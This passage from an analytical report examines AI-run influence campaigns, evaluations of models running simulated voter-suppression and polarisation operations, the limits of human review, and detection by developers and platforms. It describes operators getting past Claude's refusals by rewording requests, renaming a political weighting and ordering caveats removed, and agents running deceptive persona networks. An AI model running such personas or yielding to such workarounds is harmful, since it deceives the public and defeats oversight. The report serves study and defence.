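The Kenyan operator's campaign ranks near the bottom of both scales. The operator had often already drafted the fifty topics and tweets, and Claude only made them sound more human. Some tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart. In several sessions Claude delivered the posts in a panel with a button for copying them all, and a person had to take the next step. Anthropic found that the operator had settled the core messages before using Claude, and that Claude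 added volume and an appearance of authenticity. The operator used the same routine to advertise Kenyan shops, with a link in every fifth post.

The Bangladeshi operation would have kept posting videos for a month or more without its operator, because its software queued them that far ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, so these totals equal 100 batches.

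The operator spread this work over 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, so each account produced three or four of the known batches on average. Anthropic doesn't report whether the operator opened the accounts by hand. If so, getting new ones was a regular manual task in a process that otherwise needed little attention.

Claude had slightly more discretion here than the fixed batches suggest. The script set the number of stories, and the operator chose the party to support and the emotive topics and wanted the stories "hot and aggressive". But Claude made up the events, including what each story accused a politician of doing. Once the stories were written, Claude could not hold back a weak one or answer viewers, and videos queued a month ahead could not reflect the news of the week they appeared.

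Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous. It falls between Olejnik's semi-automated and fully automated modes. People reviewed too little of the output for the first, and nothing suggests that viewers' reactions changed the next batch, as the second requires.

### The campaigns reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns with minimal human involvement. American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that the operators had downloaded Chinese open-weight models and built agents with them. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

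According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. The Turkish broadcaster A News wrote that agents did "nearly the entire process", and the Israeli news site Ynet described the campaigns as completely autonomous. All three outlets were retelling the same article, so the stronger wording is not additional evidence.

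Even "every stage" probably doesn't cover all eight jobs in running a persona network. In the published reports, the officials mentioned agents opening accounts, posting and coordinating, but not choosing a campaign's aims, or measuring the response and revising the plan. People also selected the models and disabled the safeguards.

The Iranian campaign worried the officials most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and spread popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. If the officials are right, the campaign was highly automated. Its place on the discretion scale is less clear, because an agent could have chosen the memes itself or taken them from an operator's list.

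Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that China tested the same methods, which could mean something smaller than a full campaign.

Almost everything known about these two campaigns, including the claims about state backing, the number of agents and the disabled safeguards, comes from people the newspaper did not name. The officials were not authorised to speak publicly, and the press accounts include no logs or prompts that would show who made which decision. Meta gave the general claim some support in August, when it reported that operators were building AI into systems that could produce and spread material with very little human help.

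A News and Al Bayan both report that the campaigns were relatively crude, but neither explains how. Unconvincing personas would suggest a weak model or poor instructions, while clumsy timing might only reflect badly written surrounding software. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told *The New York Times* that agents "can be fairly sophisticated" and can blend in with human users. He was describing what agents can do, which may be more than the agents in these campaigns did.

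#### IntelEye

A named person has described the set-up of only one known campaign, one of the two Israeli ones. Former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO founded the company behind it, IntelEye, in Tel Aviv in 2023. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed that the company had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents built on DeepSeek ran about 1,000 of them. The agents commented on posts and videos about the coming Israeli election and tried to start conversations. Some comments supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him.

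Ynet, citing Sellek, reports that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement. If so, IntelEye would rank near the top of both scales, and its model would have had more discretion than the one in the 2025 commercial network.

Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign. He says IntelEye was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect them. He admits that it should have told the platforms. A Meta spokesman said the activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

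The comments took both sides of the argument about Netanyahu, which fits Sellek's account of a test, because a test has no client whose side it must take. An operator might also have posted on both sides to inflame the argument or to make the accounts look active before selling their services. Whatever the purpose, the people who received the comments had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

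Sellek also has an interest in saying that the model chose everything, since that would mean nobody at IntelEye decided to spread any particular message about Netanyahu. An outsider can't check the claim without seeing the agents' instructions. If those instructions told the agents to discuss the election, the company would have chosen the subject and left the model to choose the angle.

His description doesn't entirely match the officials' general one. They said agents opened the accounts, but IntelEye bought its own. It is unclear why only a tenth of its accounts were in use. The platforms may have blocked the others, or the company may never have activated them. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agents were supposed to increase engagement with their comments, but that Sellek said they were not very successful.

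The evidence so far supports these placements:

| Campaign | Automation | Discretion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Low: a person prepared each batch and moved the posts out of Claude | Low: mainly wording | Sessions that Anthropic examined |
| Bangladesh | High, except perhaps for the supply of accounts | Fairly low: invented the events in the stories, but chose no actions | Sessions that Anthropic examined |
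| Iran | High | Unknown | Unnamed officials and researchers |
| China | High, if it was more than a trial | Unknown | Unnamed officials and researchers |
| IntelEye | High | High: topics and texts | The company's co-founder |

### How well models run a simulated campaign

Anthropic has tested whether its models could run a campaign by themselves. It published the first results in *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks.

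The test had two scenarios. In one, a user told the model to run fake grassroots accounts that would discourage people from turning out for a particular candidate. In the other, the model had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with messages tailored to each culture. The model used simulated social media tools while simulated moderators and opponents tried to obstruct it.

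Anthropic used helpful-only models, test versions with less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It checked 70 success criteria in each scenario and reported the average share that each model met:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

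Mythos Preview met about 42 criteria in the first scenario and 29 in the second. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not manage personas and their network effectively by itself, coordinate the delivery of content, or carry out large-scale campaigns to manipulate individuals. Independent evaluators got similar results.

Less than five months later, a newer model came close to the maximum score on a revised test. Anthropic describes it in *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026). The model had to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, in which it acquired accounts, posted from them and tracked the results. The simulation banned some accounts and limited the rate of activity to see whether the model could adapt. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty,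 which varied the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 earned 92 per cent of the available points in the first scenario. Because the scoring changed, comparing that figure with the 59.5 per cent from April doesn't show how much the models improved. The September scores are comparable with one another, and Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 by at least five points in both scenarios.

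#### An inconclusive threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for this kind of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from beginning to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10 per cent human oversight. For Tier 2, the model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their knowledge.

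Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The test appears saturated, meaning the model scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Claude also played the people the campaign was supposed to influence, and a simulated user can't show whether a real person would come to trust a persona or whether a change of mind would last.

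The 10 per cent limit would also be hard to apply to real campaigns, since it could refer to working hours, steps or decisions. The Bangladeshi operator may have spent very little time on each batch but had made every decision about whom to support and when to publish. Human oversight could therefore be less than 10 per cent if measured by hours, but would be far more if measured by important decisions.

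Anthropic's April finding that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction is a fair description of that model, but it is out of date for the strongest models. In September, Anthropic did not repeat the finding and wrote instead that helpful-only Mythos 5.1 showed operational capability in running influence campaigns. It added that nobody had established how well those campaigns would work on real people.

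The fully trained versions of the models refused the tasks in both tests. Olejnik's small models refused nothing, perhaps partly because each request was for a single political comment rather than a plan to suppress votes. The operators in the September campaigns had reportedly turned off most safeguards, so the helpful-only versions are the better comparison for what their agents might have done.

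### Running unattended and running well

The officials' claim that agents handled every stage of campaigns in 2026 and Anthropic's April finding that one of its most capable models needed people for most steps can both be true. The officials described who carried out the work, while Anthropic scored how well a model did it.

Suppose the operator in the toll example leaves a model in charge of forty personas for a month. In the first week, the platform suspends twelve of them, and the model keeps posting from the other twenty-eight. Marta, who has a son, says she never had children. Five personas reply to the teacher on the same afternoon with nearly the same joke about the school roof. None of these mistakes stops the software, so the campaign runs all month without human intervention. An evaluator would still mark it down for losing accounts, contradicting a biography and coordinating badly,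 which are similar to the weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

A persona network can survive many such mistakes because its personas depend so little on one another. If four in ten fail, the other six keep talking. IntelEye's agents were active even though nine tenths of the company's accounts were not in use.

A poor campaign can be worth running if it is cheap. The Internet Research Agency paid its writers for bad comments as well as good ones. Once software has been built to write the comments, another failed one costs almost nothing, although it may help an investigator trace the network.

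The September test shows that a model can now run a long campaign unattended and score well in a simulation. It doesn't show that the Iranian or Israeli agents did the same. They ran on different models, and their operators had to connect those models to real platforms, whereas Anthropic gave its model working tools. The simulation imitated platforms' bans and limits, but a real platform can change its methods after seeing how a network behaves.

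People can also run an operation well with little automation. In its September report, Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions when discussing the hacking cases. Autonomy made attacks faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones. In the Central African Republic influence operation, a Russian-speaking operator likewise supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four, above the far more automated one in Bangladesh, because a local FM station broadcast the material every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created that station in 2017, according to investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project.

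## Human review, and why it thins or persists

The clerk who pastes in Marta's replies handles every one, but he reviews a reply only if he reads it and can refuse to post it. A network that could run all month without people may still have an operator who checks it every morning.

An operator can review a network in four ways:

- To approve each action, a person reads what the model proposes and says yes or no before anything goes out.
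- To approve rules, a person decides in advance what the accounts may do, for example "never name the client", and software lets through whatever the rules allow.
- To sample, a person reads a small share of the actions, usually after publication.
- To look only at results, a person checks totals such as replies, followers and suspended accounts, and reads no posts.

Having a reviewer approve each action is the only way to stop an unforeseen bad post before strangers read it. But it also slows every conversation to the reviewer's pace. If the teacher answers Marta at midnight and the reviewer starts work at nine, Marta can't reply until nine.

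### The hours it takes

Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts, each account takes 20 actions a day, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to judge an action. Approving everything takes:

1,000 × 20 × 20 seconds = 400,000 seconds ≈ 111 hours a day

Reviewing 20,000 actions would take fourteen people working eight-hour shifts, which a government could easily supply but a lone operator couldn't. Writing 20,000 items at the Internet Research Agency's fastest pace, one every seven minutes, would take about 290 people. Many of the actions would be "likes", which need no writing, but reviewing a model's work would still take much less labor than doing the work by hand.

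Twenty seconds is enough to read a reply, but probably not to check it against Marta's biography or a news article. At two minutes per action, the network would need 83 reviewers, about as many people as the agency had on its whole American project.

An operator could save time by reviewing only the riskier actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. If a quarter of the network's actions are posts and comments, and the operator lets likes and shares through without review, four reviewers are enough. These figures exclude the posts that the model decided to ignore. A reviewer who sees only proposed actions never learns that the model passed over the teacher.

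Sampling takes far less time. A 1 per cent sample of the day's 20,000 actions is 200 actions, which take about 67 minutes to read. Suppose 50 of the 20,000 go wrong, say because some personas start attacking the mayor, who is the client's ally. Each has a 99 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so the reviewer has about a 60.5 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing all 50 and a 39.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the same fault recurs every day, the chance of seeing it within a week rises to 97 per cent.

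A reviewer can sample only what somebody has recorded. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20 per cent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. People who run persona networks may record more, because they already keep a record for each persona.

An operator can check results in a few minutes, but the totals can improve for reasons the operator wouldn't like. In El and Zou's experiment, an operator who saw only the votes for Qwen's posts would have recorded a success and missed the rise in false claims.

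### What happens when people write rules

Rules seem to offer control with little effort, since a person has to think about each one only once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

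One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who judged every action and 54 per cent for those who had help from the model. Most of their rules, 114 of 140, postponed the decision by having the assistant ask first, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

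Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended. The gap between that group and the group with a model's help was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern of "ask" rules still points to a difficulty for operators. If an operator orders the model to check before answering journalists, someone has to be available whenever a journalist writes. Writing "allow" instead avoids this but leaves the decision to the model.

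A program also has to detect when a rule applies. Yan built one that used Claude to classify an agent's tools by their likely consequences. In tests of "never" rules, it missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. A rule such as "never attack a friend of the client" would be harder to apply than a ban on deleting files, because the program would have to identify the client's friends and detect sarcasm.

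Even a clear refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the operator stops Marta from criticising the mayor, a model that still predicts such criticism will draw replies could have Pavel make it instead.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

A reviewer may look at everything and still catch little. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers typically gave the routine work to the machine and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

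Automating a process makes the operator's job harder in two ways. Operators maintain their understanding of a process by running it, and they get less practice once a machine takes over. They also have to watch for rare faults, which is hard to sustain. A blog post, *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes Bainbridge's point that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that these problems had persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

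By this standard, a reviewer who reads the 200 sampled posts in one sitting will start to lose focus before the halfway point. Posts are more varied than control-room dials, so the reviewer may last longer. But the daily samples contain an average of only one bad post every two days, and the reviewer has to stay alert for it through 67 minutes of reading acceptable posts.

Human review has a different weakness when the machine suggests an answer: automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

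| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors responded to advice they thought came from an AI, and that advice was wrong more often than a real product's might be. Marta's posts would be harder to judge than mammograms in one respect, because they have no correct rating. People can disagree about whether a joke suits a bus driver, and it is easy to give a fluent draft the benefit of the doubt.

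#### Users of AI agents in 2026

The best recent data on approvals come from programmers who use Claude Code. By default, the tool asked for permission before each action, but users could choose "auto-approve" to skip this step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

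The experienced users were still paying attention, interrupting Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Software suits this kind of supervision because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The operator of a persona network has no similar test for a post that subtly contradicts the client's position.

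Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably for harmless commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence came from a controlled test in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

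Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own work. But other researchers have reached a similar view of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

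If the person reading the 1 per cent sample recognised bad posts only as often as the testers recognised dangerous commands, the daily chance of catching at least one of the fifty would fall from 39.5 per cent to under 7 per cent. The chance over a week would be about 38 per cent. Nobody has measured how often reviewers recognise bad posts in propaganda work, and a professional censor might do much better than a hurried programmer.

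People seem to review plans more closely than individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. An operator who checks every line of a campaign plan may still approve the resulting posts with little review.

### The military's case for speed

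Some organisations want agents because people are too slow. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) described a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted a system of agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations" aimed at foreign audiences. It wrote that the information environment "moves too fast" for military personnel to adequately engage and influence people online. It expected such a program to let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

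The system would collect material from the internet, analyse the situation and respond with messages that suited the command's objectives. It would also study people who tried to discredit those messages and use the results to write to them individually. The command wanted to test campaigns on simulated individuals and models of whole societies.

A spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that the Defense Department's rules for AI require "human oversight and decision-making". If that means a person must approve every message, it is hard to reconcile with the command's reason for wanting the system. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of hundreds of replies brings back the delay that the agents were supposed to remove. Oversight is easier to combine with speed if officers approve the rules and plans, read samples, and can shut the system down. The document is a wish list and doesn't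 show which arrangement the command would choose or whether it has bought anything.

The armed forces also have reasons to review what their agents publish. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that outsiders can divert agents from their task, so a campaign might publish material that the military never intended. Exposure is embarrassing even when the agents work as intended. In 2022 researchers revealed a network of accounts run by Central Command. The network had failed to attract much of an audience, but its exposure still caused the Pentagon trouble.

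### State media, and review for loyalty

Russian state media already had editors when their staff began using Claude. Anthropic closed four accounts in a case it labels GTG-24015. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of the Russian state news agency, who turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Another user, a contractor, wrote Spanish articles under the "editorial watch" of a Sputnik presenter and producer. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions, news tickers and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

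The operation used Claude as a sub-editor and already had professional editors, so people could correct Claude's work, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they did. One post from Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly, which could mean that an editor approved it unchanged or that nobody reviewed it.

In a Russian state-media operation that Anthropic doesn't identify by number, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The user was reviewing the text to make it more useful as propaganda, at the expense of accuracy. Human review of an influence operation keeps the operator in control of the message but doesn't protect readers.

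A state outlet has political reasons to review its output carefully. An official broadcaster that gets the approved wording wrong may embarrass its government, and the editor may lose their job, whereas a mistake by a fake persona posing as a bus driver embarrasses nobody. The Internet Research Agency's reviewers and the Iranian opposition network's approval committee also had a political line to protect.

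In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator also used Claude to help review employees, scoring their articles against a set of criteria and asking Claude whom to keep or dismiss, and had a process for firing people after three strikes. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept it.

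These few cases show that some organisations with a political line check whether texts follow it, but not how carefully they read each text or how long they spend on it.

### Handing the review to another model

An operator with too much to read can have a second model read it. In Olejnik's experiment with small models, the model that scored the replies made 115,200 judgements. A person spending 20 seconds on each would have needed 640 hours. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* treats automated scoring as a step towards campaigns that check their own quality on private hardware, without human raters.

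A second model may catch more than a tired person. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that 86 per cent of the testers let through. If a similar check caught 89 per cent of the network's fifty bad posts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the acceptable ones, the operator would have about 244 posts to read, including about 44 of the bad ones. Reading them would take around 80 minutes, only slightly longer than reading the random sample, which would contain half a bad post on average. Both rates could be far worse for propaganda, since a dangerous command is easier to define than an off-message joke.

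The operator would still have to write the criteria and read what the model flagged. If the operator stops doing both, nobody is reviewing the network, even if the software still runs checks. Reading summaries instead of posts brings a similar risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

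### Who is likely to stop reading

Lone operators and small firms with disposable personas have the least reason to keep human review. Reviewing would take up most of their working day, and they can delete a persona that says something foolish. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that nobody knew the news was fake, and let the software queue it. IntelEye's co-founder said its agents also worked unattended.

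Firms that sell campaigns have a client to satisfy, so they will probably approve the themes and watch the totals. The client is likely to see a dashboard, which won't show that the personas have begun to exaggerate. A complaint about a particular post might prompt reviewers to read posts again for a while.

State broadcasters and disciplined political movements are the most likely to keep having people approve wording. They already employ editors, their names or doctrines are attached to the text, and whoever approves a wrong phrase can face consequences. That risk separates their reviewers from the programmers in Anthropic's studies, who were trying to finish a task and saw each prompt as an interruption. But an editor can also protect himself by signing off on text he hasn't read.

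Armed forces will probably keep a formal requirement for human oversight because they have to answer for mistakes. But they also want speed, so their reviewers will probably move from checking individual messages to checking rules and samples.

The same operator may also review some kinds of output more closely than others. An article can wait for a committee to review it, but a live conversation can't wait long without arousing suspicion, and few people would spend 20 seconds reviewing a "like". Review is therefore likely to disappear first from the small decisions about whom to answer and whom to ignore. Agentic persona management also gives these decisions to the model.

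## Checks from outside the operation

When an operator stops reading what the personas post, three checks can still interrupt the campaign. The model can refuse a request, the company that developed it can close the operator's account, and the social media platform can remove the personas.

### What happened when Claude refused

Anthropic reports that Claude refused requests in two of the nine influence operations it described in September 2026. Claude also refused some requests in a separate operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. In other exchanges Claude objected without refusing.

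| Operation | What Claude refused or objected to | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Central African Republic | Political weighting in staff scores | Renamed the weighting and kept it |
| Malaysia | A dossier it identified as political defamation, and wording that evoked a psychological operation | Negotiated milder wording |
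| Russian state media | Presenting unverified claims as fact | Told Claude to drop the caveats |
| Recruitment in Syria | Covert interrogation, and fake personas in large numbers | Not reported, though Claude also drafted and translated messages to targets |

The refusal to name militants may have protected someone, although Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone could still be identified from the anonymous version. No refusal in the table prevented an operator from using Claude for other work.

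Rewording a request works because the requested text often doesn't show who will sign it. A request for a bus driver's complaint about a bridge toll looks the same whether it comes from a novelist or someone running forty personas. In Anthropic's simulated campaigns, the fully trained models refused, but the testers had given them the whole plan.

But operators don't always hide their purpose. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make his posts look like spontaneous comments instead of a coordinated campaign, and Anthropic mentions no refusal in that case.

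The published cases probably understate what refusals achieve. Someone who gave up after a model refused to create a hundred fake voters would be unlikely to appear among a developer's most notable cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how many requests Claude refused or accepted, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from these cases.

### Bans, shared traces and returning users

A developer can examine months of an account's activity together and see a campaign that no single request reveals. Anthropic found the operator through its own detection systems or investigations in seven of the nine influence cases, and through tips in the other two. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner pointed it towards the operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI about users who had returned to its service led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

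A ban can stop a campaign before it finds an audience but after it has published a great deal. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the French advertising agency's network early, but the network had already published its 8,913 articles. The agency's websites were running near-identical stories by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic disrupted it.

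After a ban, developers share "indicators", traces such as web domains, server addresses, account names and code repositories that help others recognise the same operation. In the French case, one identifier from the hosting service tied about seventy apparently unrelated news sites to a single account. A platform that receives the list of sites can search for accounts that link to them. Meta publishes its own indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so independent researchers can use them too. Operators can also read them and replace whatever has been exposed.

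Banned users return because new accounts are easy to open. Anthropic found operators disguising their locations, registering with foreign phone numbers and reaching Claude through other companies' services. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. A ban also leaves operators with their own files, which they can give to another model the same day. In the Central African case, reused templates and standing instructions showed that most of the planning had happened before anyone wrote to Claude.

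Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again, so it built detection around how he worked. His program always asked for the same batch, and Anthropic lists this output format among the operation's indicators. A fixed routine can identify a returning user with a new name and address, until he changes it. Anthropic doesn't publish how many returning banned users it catches.

### Meta's removals

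A platform doesn't need to know which model an operator uses. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network in Israel that probably sold influence to several clients. The network targeted eight countries, including France, Gabon and the United States, with pages and accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of cruder automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look popular and helped them reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

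Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. By then, about 248,000 accounts, some of which may have been fake, were already following at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network also operated on TikTok, X and its own websites, where Meta could not remove anything.

Meta found this network by investigating suspected activity in the region. It also said that automated systems had removed most of IntelEye's election accounts, which were part of a different operation. Ynet attributes that statement to a Meta spokesman and mentions the commercial network in the next sentence, so a reader could easily confuse the two operations. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* treats them as separate campaigns.

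The spokesman's statement may help explain why so few of IntelEye's accounts were in use. But Ynet doesn't say how many accounts Meta removed or when, and an account that comments for a month before Meta removes it has already served part of its purpose.

Two Iranian networks also gained followers before they were taken down. The Record reports that in late 2025 Meta removed a network of about 300 accounts and pages after noticing coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations it already knew about. About 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas. The more recent network, made up of meme accounts, had almost twice as many followers, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

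Removal doesn't always end an operation. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went silent on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March to target Hungary before an election. Meta's systems typically block the campaign's adverts before anyone sees them, but its operators have responded by starting smaller campaigns with different methods.

Operators can also buy replacements for lost accounts. Meta found about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they were old enough to look established. Meta reported them as a fraud problem, but persona networks need such accounts too. Dormant accounts publish nothing, so platforms can't find them by inspecting posts and have to look for other signs.

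Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI, and Meta found them all through behaviour, technical traces or connections between accounts. Meta concludes that these methods remain effective. The cases show that networks with fluent text can be detected, but not what share of networks Meta catches, because the report can't include the ones it misses. Meta writes that it has not yet seen operators use agents extensively at scale, and that defenders probably won't keep their advantage indefinitely.

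### From identical text to improbable coordination

When a model rewords every post, investigators can no longer identify the accounts by copied wording, as they could with the bridge-toll template. They have to look for similarity in what accounts share and when, since, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains, real users normally differ somewhat in both.

Suppose 1,000 links about the bridge circulate in a week, and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. On average, they will share 20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 of the same links. The chance that they share five or more is about 1 in 40,000, so five would look suspicious for a single pair. But 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and about 1,200 of those would share five or more by chance. Real people produce many more such pairs, since they read the same front pages and reshare their friends' links.

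*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) examined this problem using 26 datasets from known influence operations and seven kinds of similarity between accounts. It almost always found a group whose members acted together significantly often, but how tightly a group clustered did not predict how well a method would recover the actual operation. An investigator therefore needs both evidence that the accounts acted alike and a good estimate of how often independent people would do so.

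Detectors are hard to test because researchers seldom know which accounts in real data are fake. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by planting their own campaigns in a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They then inserted messages that a language model had written, so they knew exactly which ones a detector should find.

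Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or left out links. A fourth method compared the meaning of messages by turning each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, even across languages. It found loud campaigns, including some in several languages, but missed quiet ones.

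It also flagged innocent channels, and did so more often for some political perspectives than others. Genuine channels with the same outlook may describe the same events in similar ways. A rule that treats near-simultaneous posts as a sign of a campaign would also catch a lot of ordinary forwarding, since one forwarded message in ten in Antonakaki and Ioannidis' data went out within about two minutes of the original.

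Such errors matter because real accounts greatly outnumber fake ones. On a platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of them fake, a detector might catch 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the real accounts. It would then flag 900 fakes and 9,990 real accounts, so about eleven in twelve flagged accounts would be real. If most of the wrongly flagged accounts belonged to one political camp, automatic removal would silence that camp more than the others.

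Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where every detector failed. A language model wrote the simulated channels, which were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Real platforms could develop a milder form of the same problem if language models come to write a large share of ordinary posts.

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how accounts' behavior changed over time, without considering what their posts meant. They recorded each account's activity as a string of symbols for posting, replying, re-sharing and pausing, with a second string for the kinds of content. They then cut the strings into short pieces and measured how much each piece differed from the earlier ones. Human accounts changed moderately.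 Bots tended to change very little or a great deal, and accounts in the same campaign changed in very similar ways.

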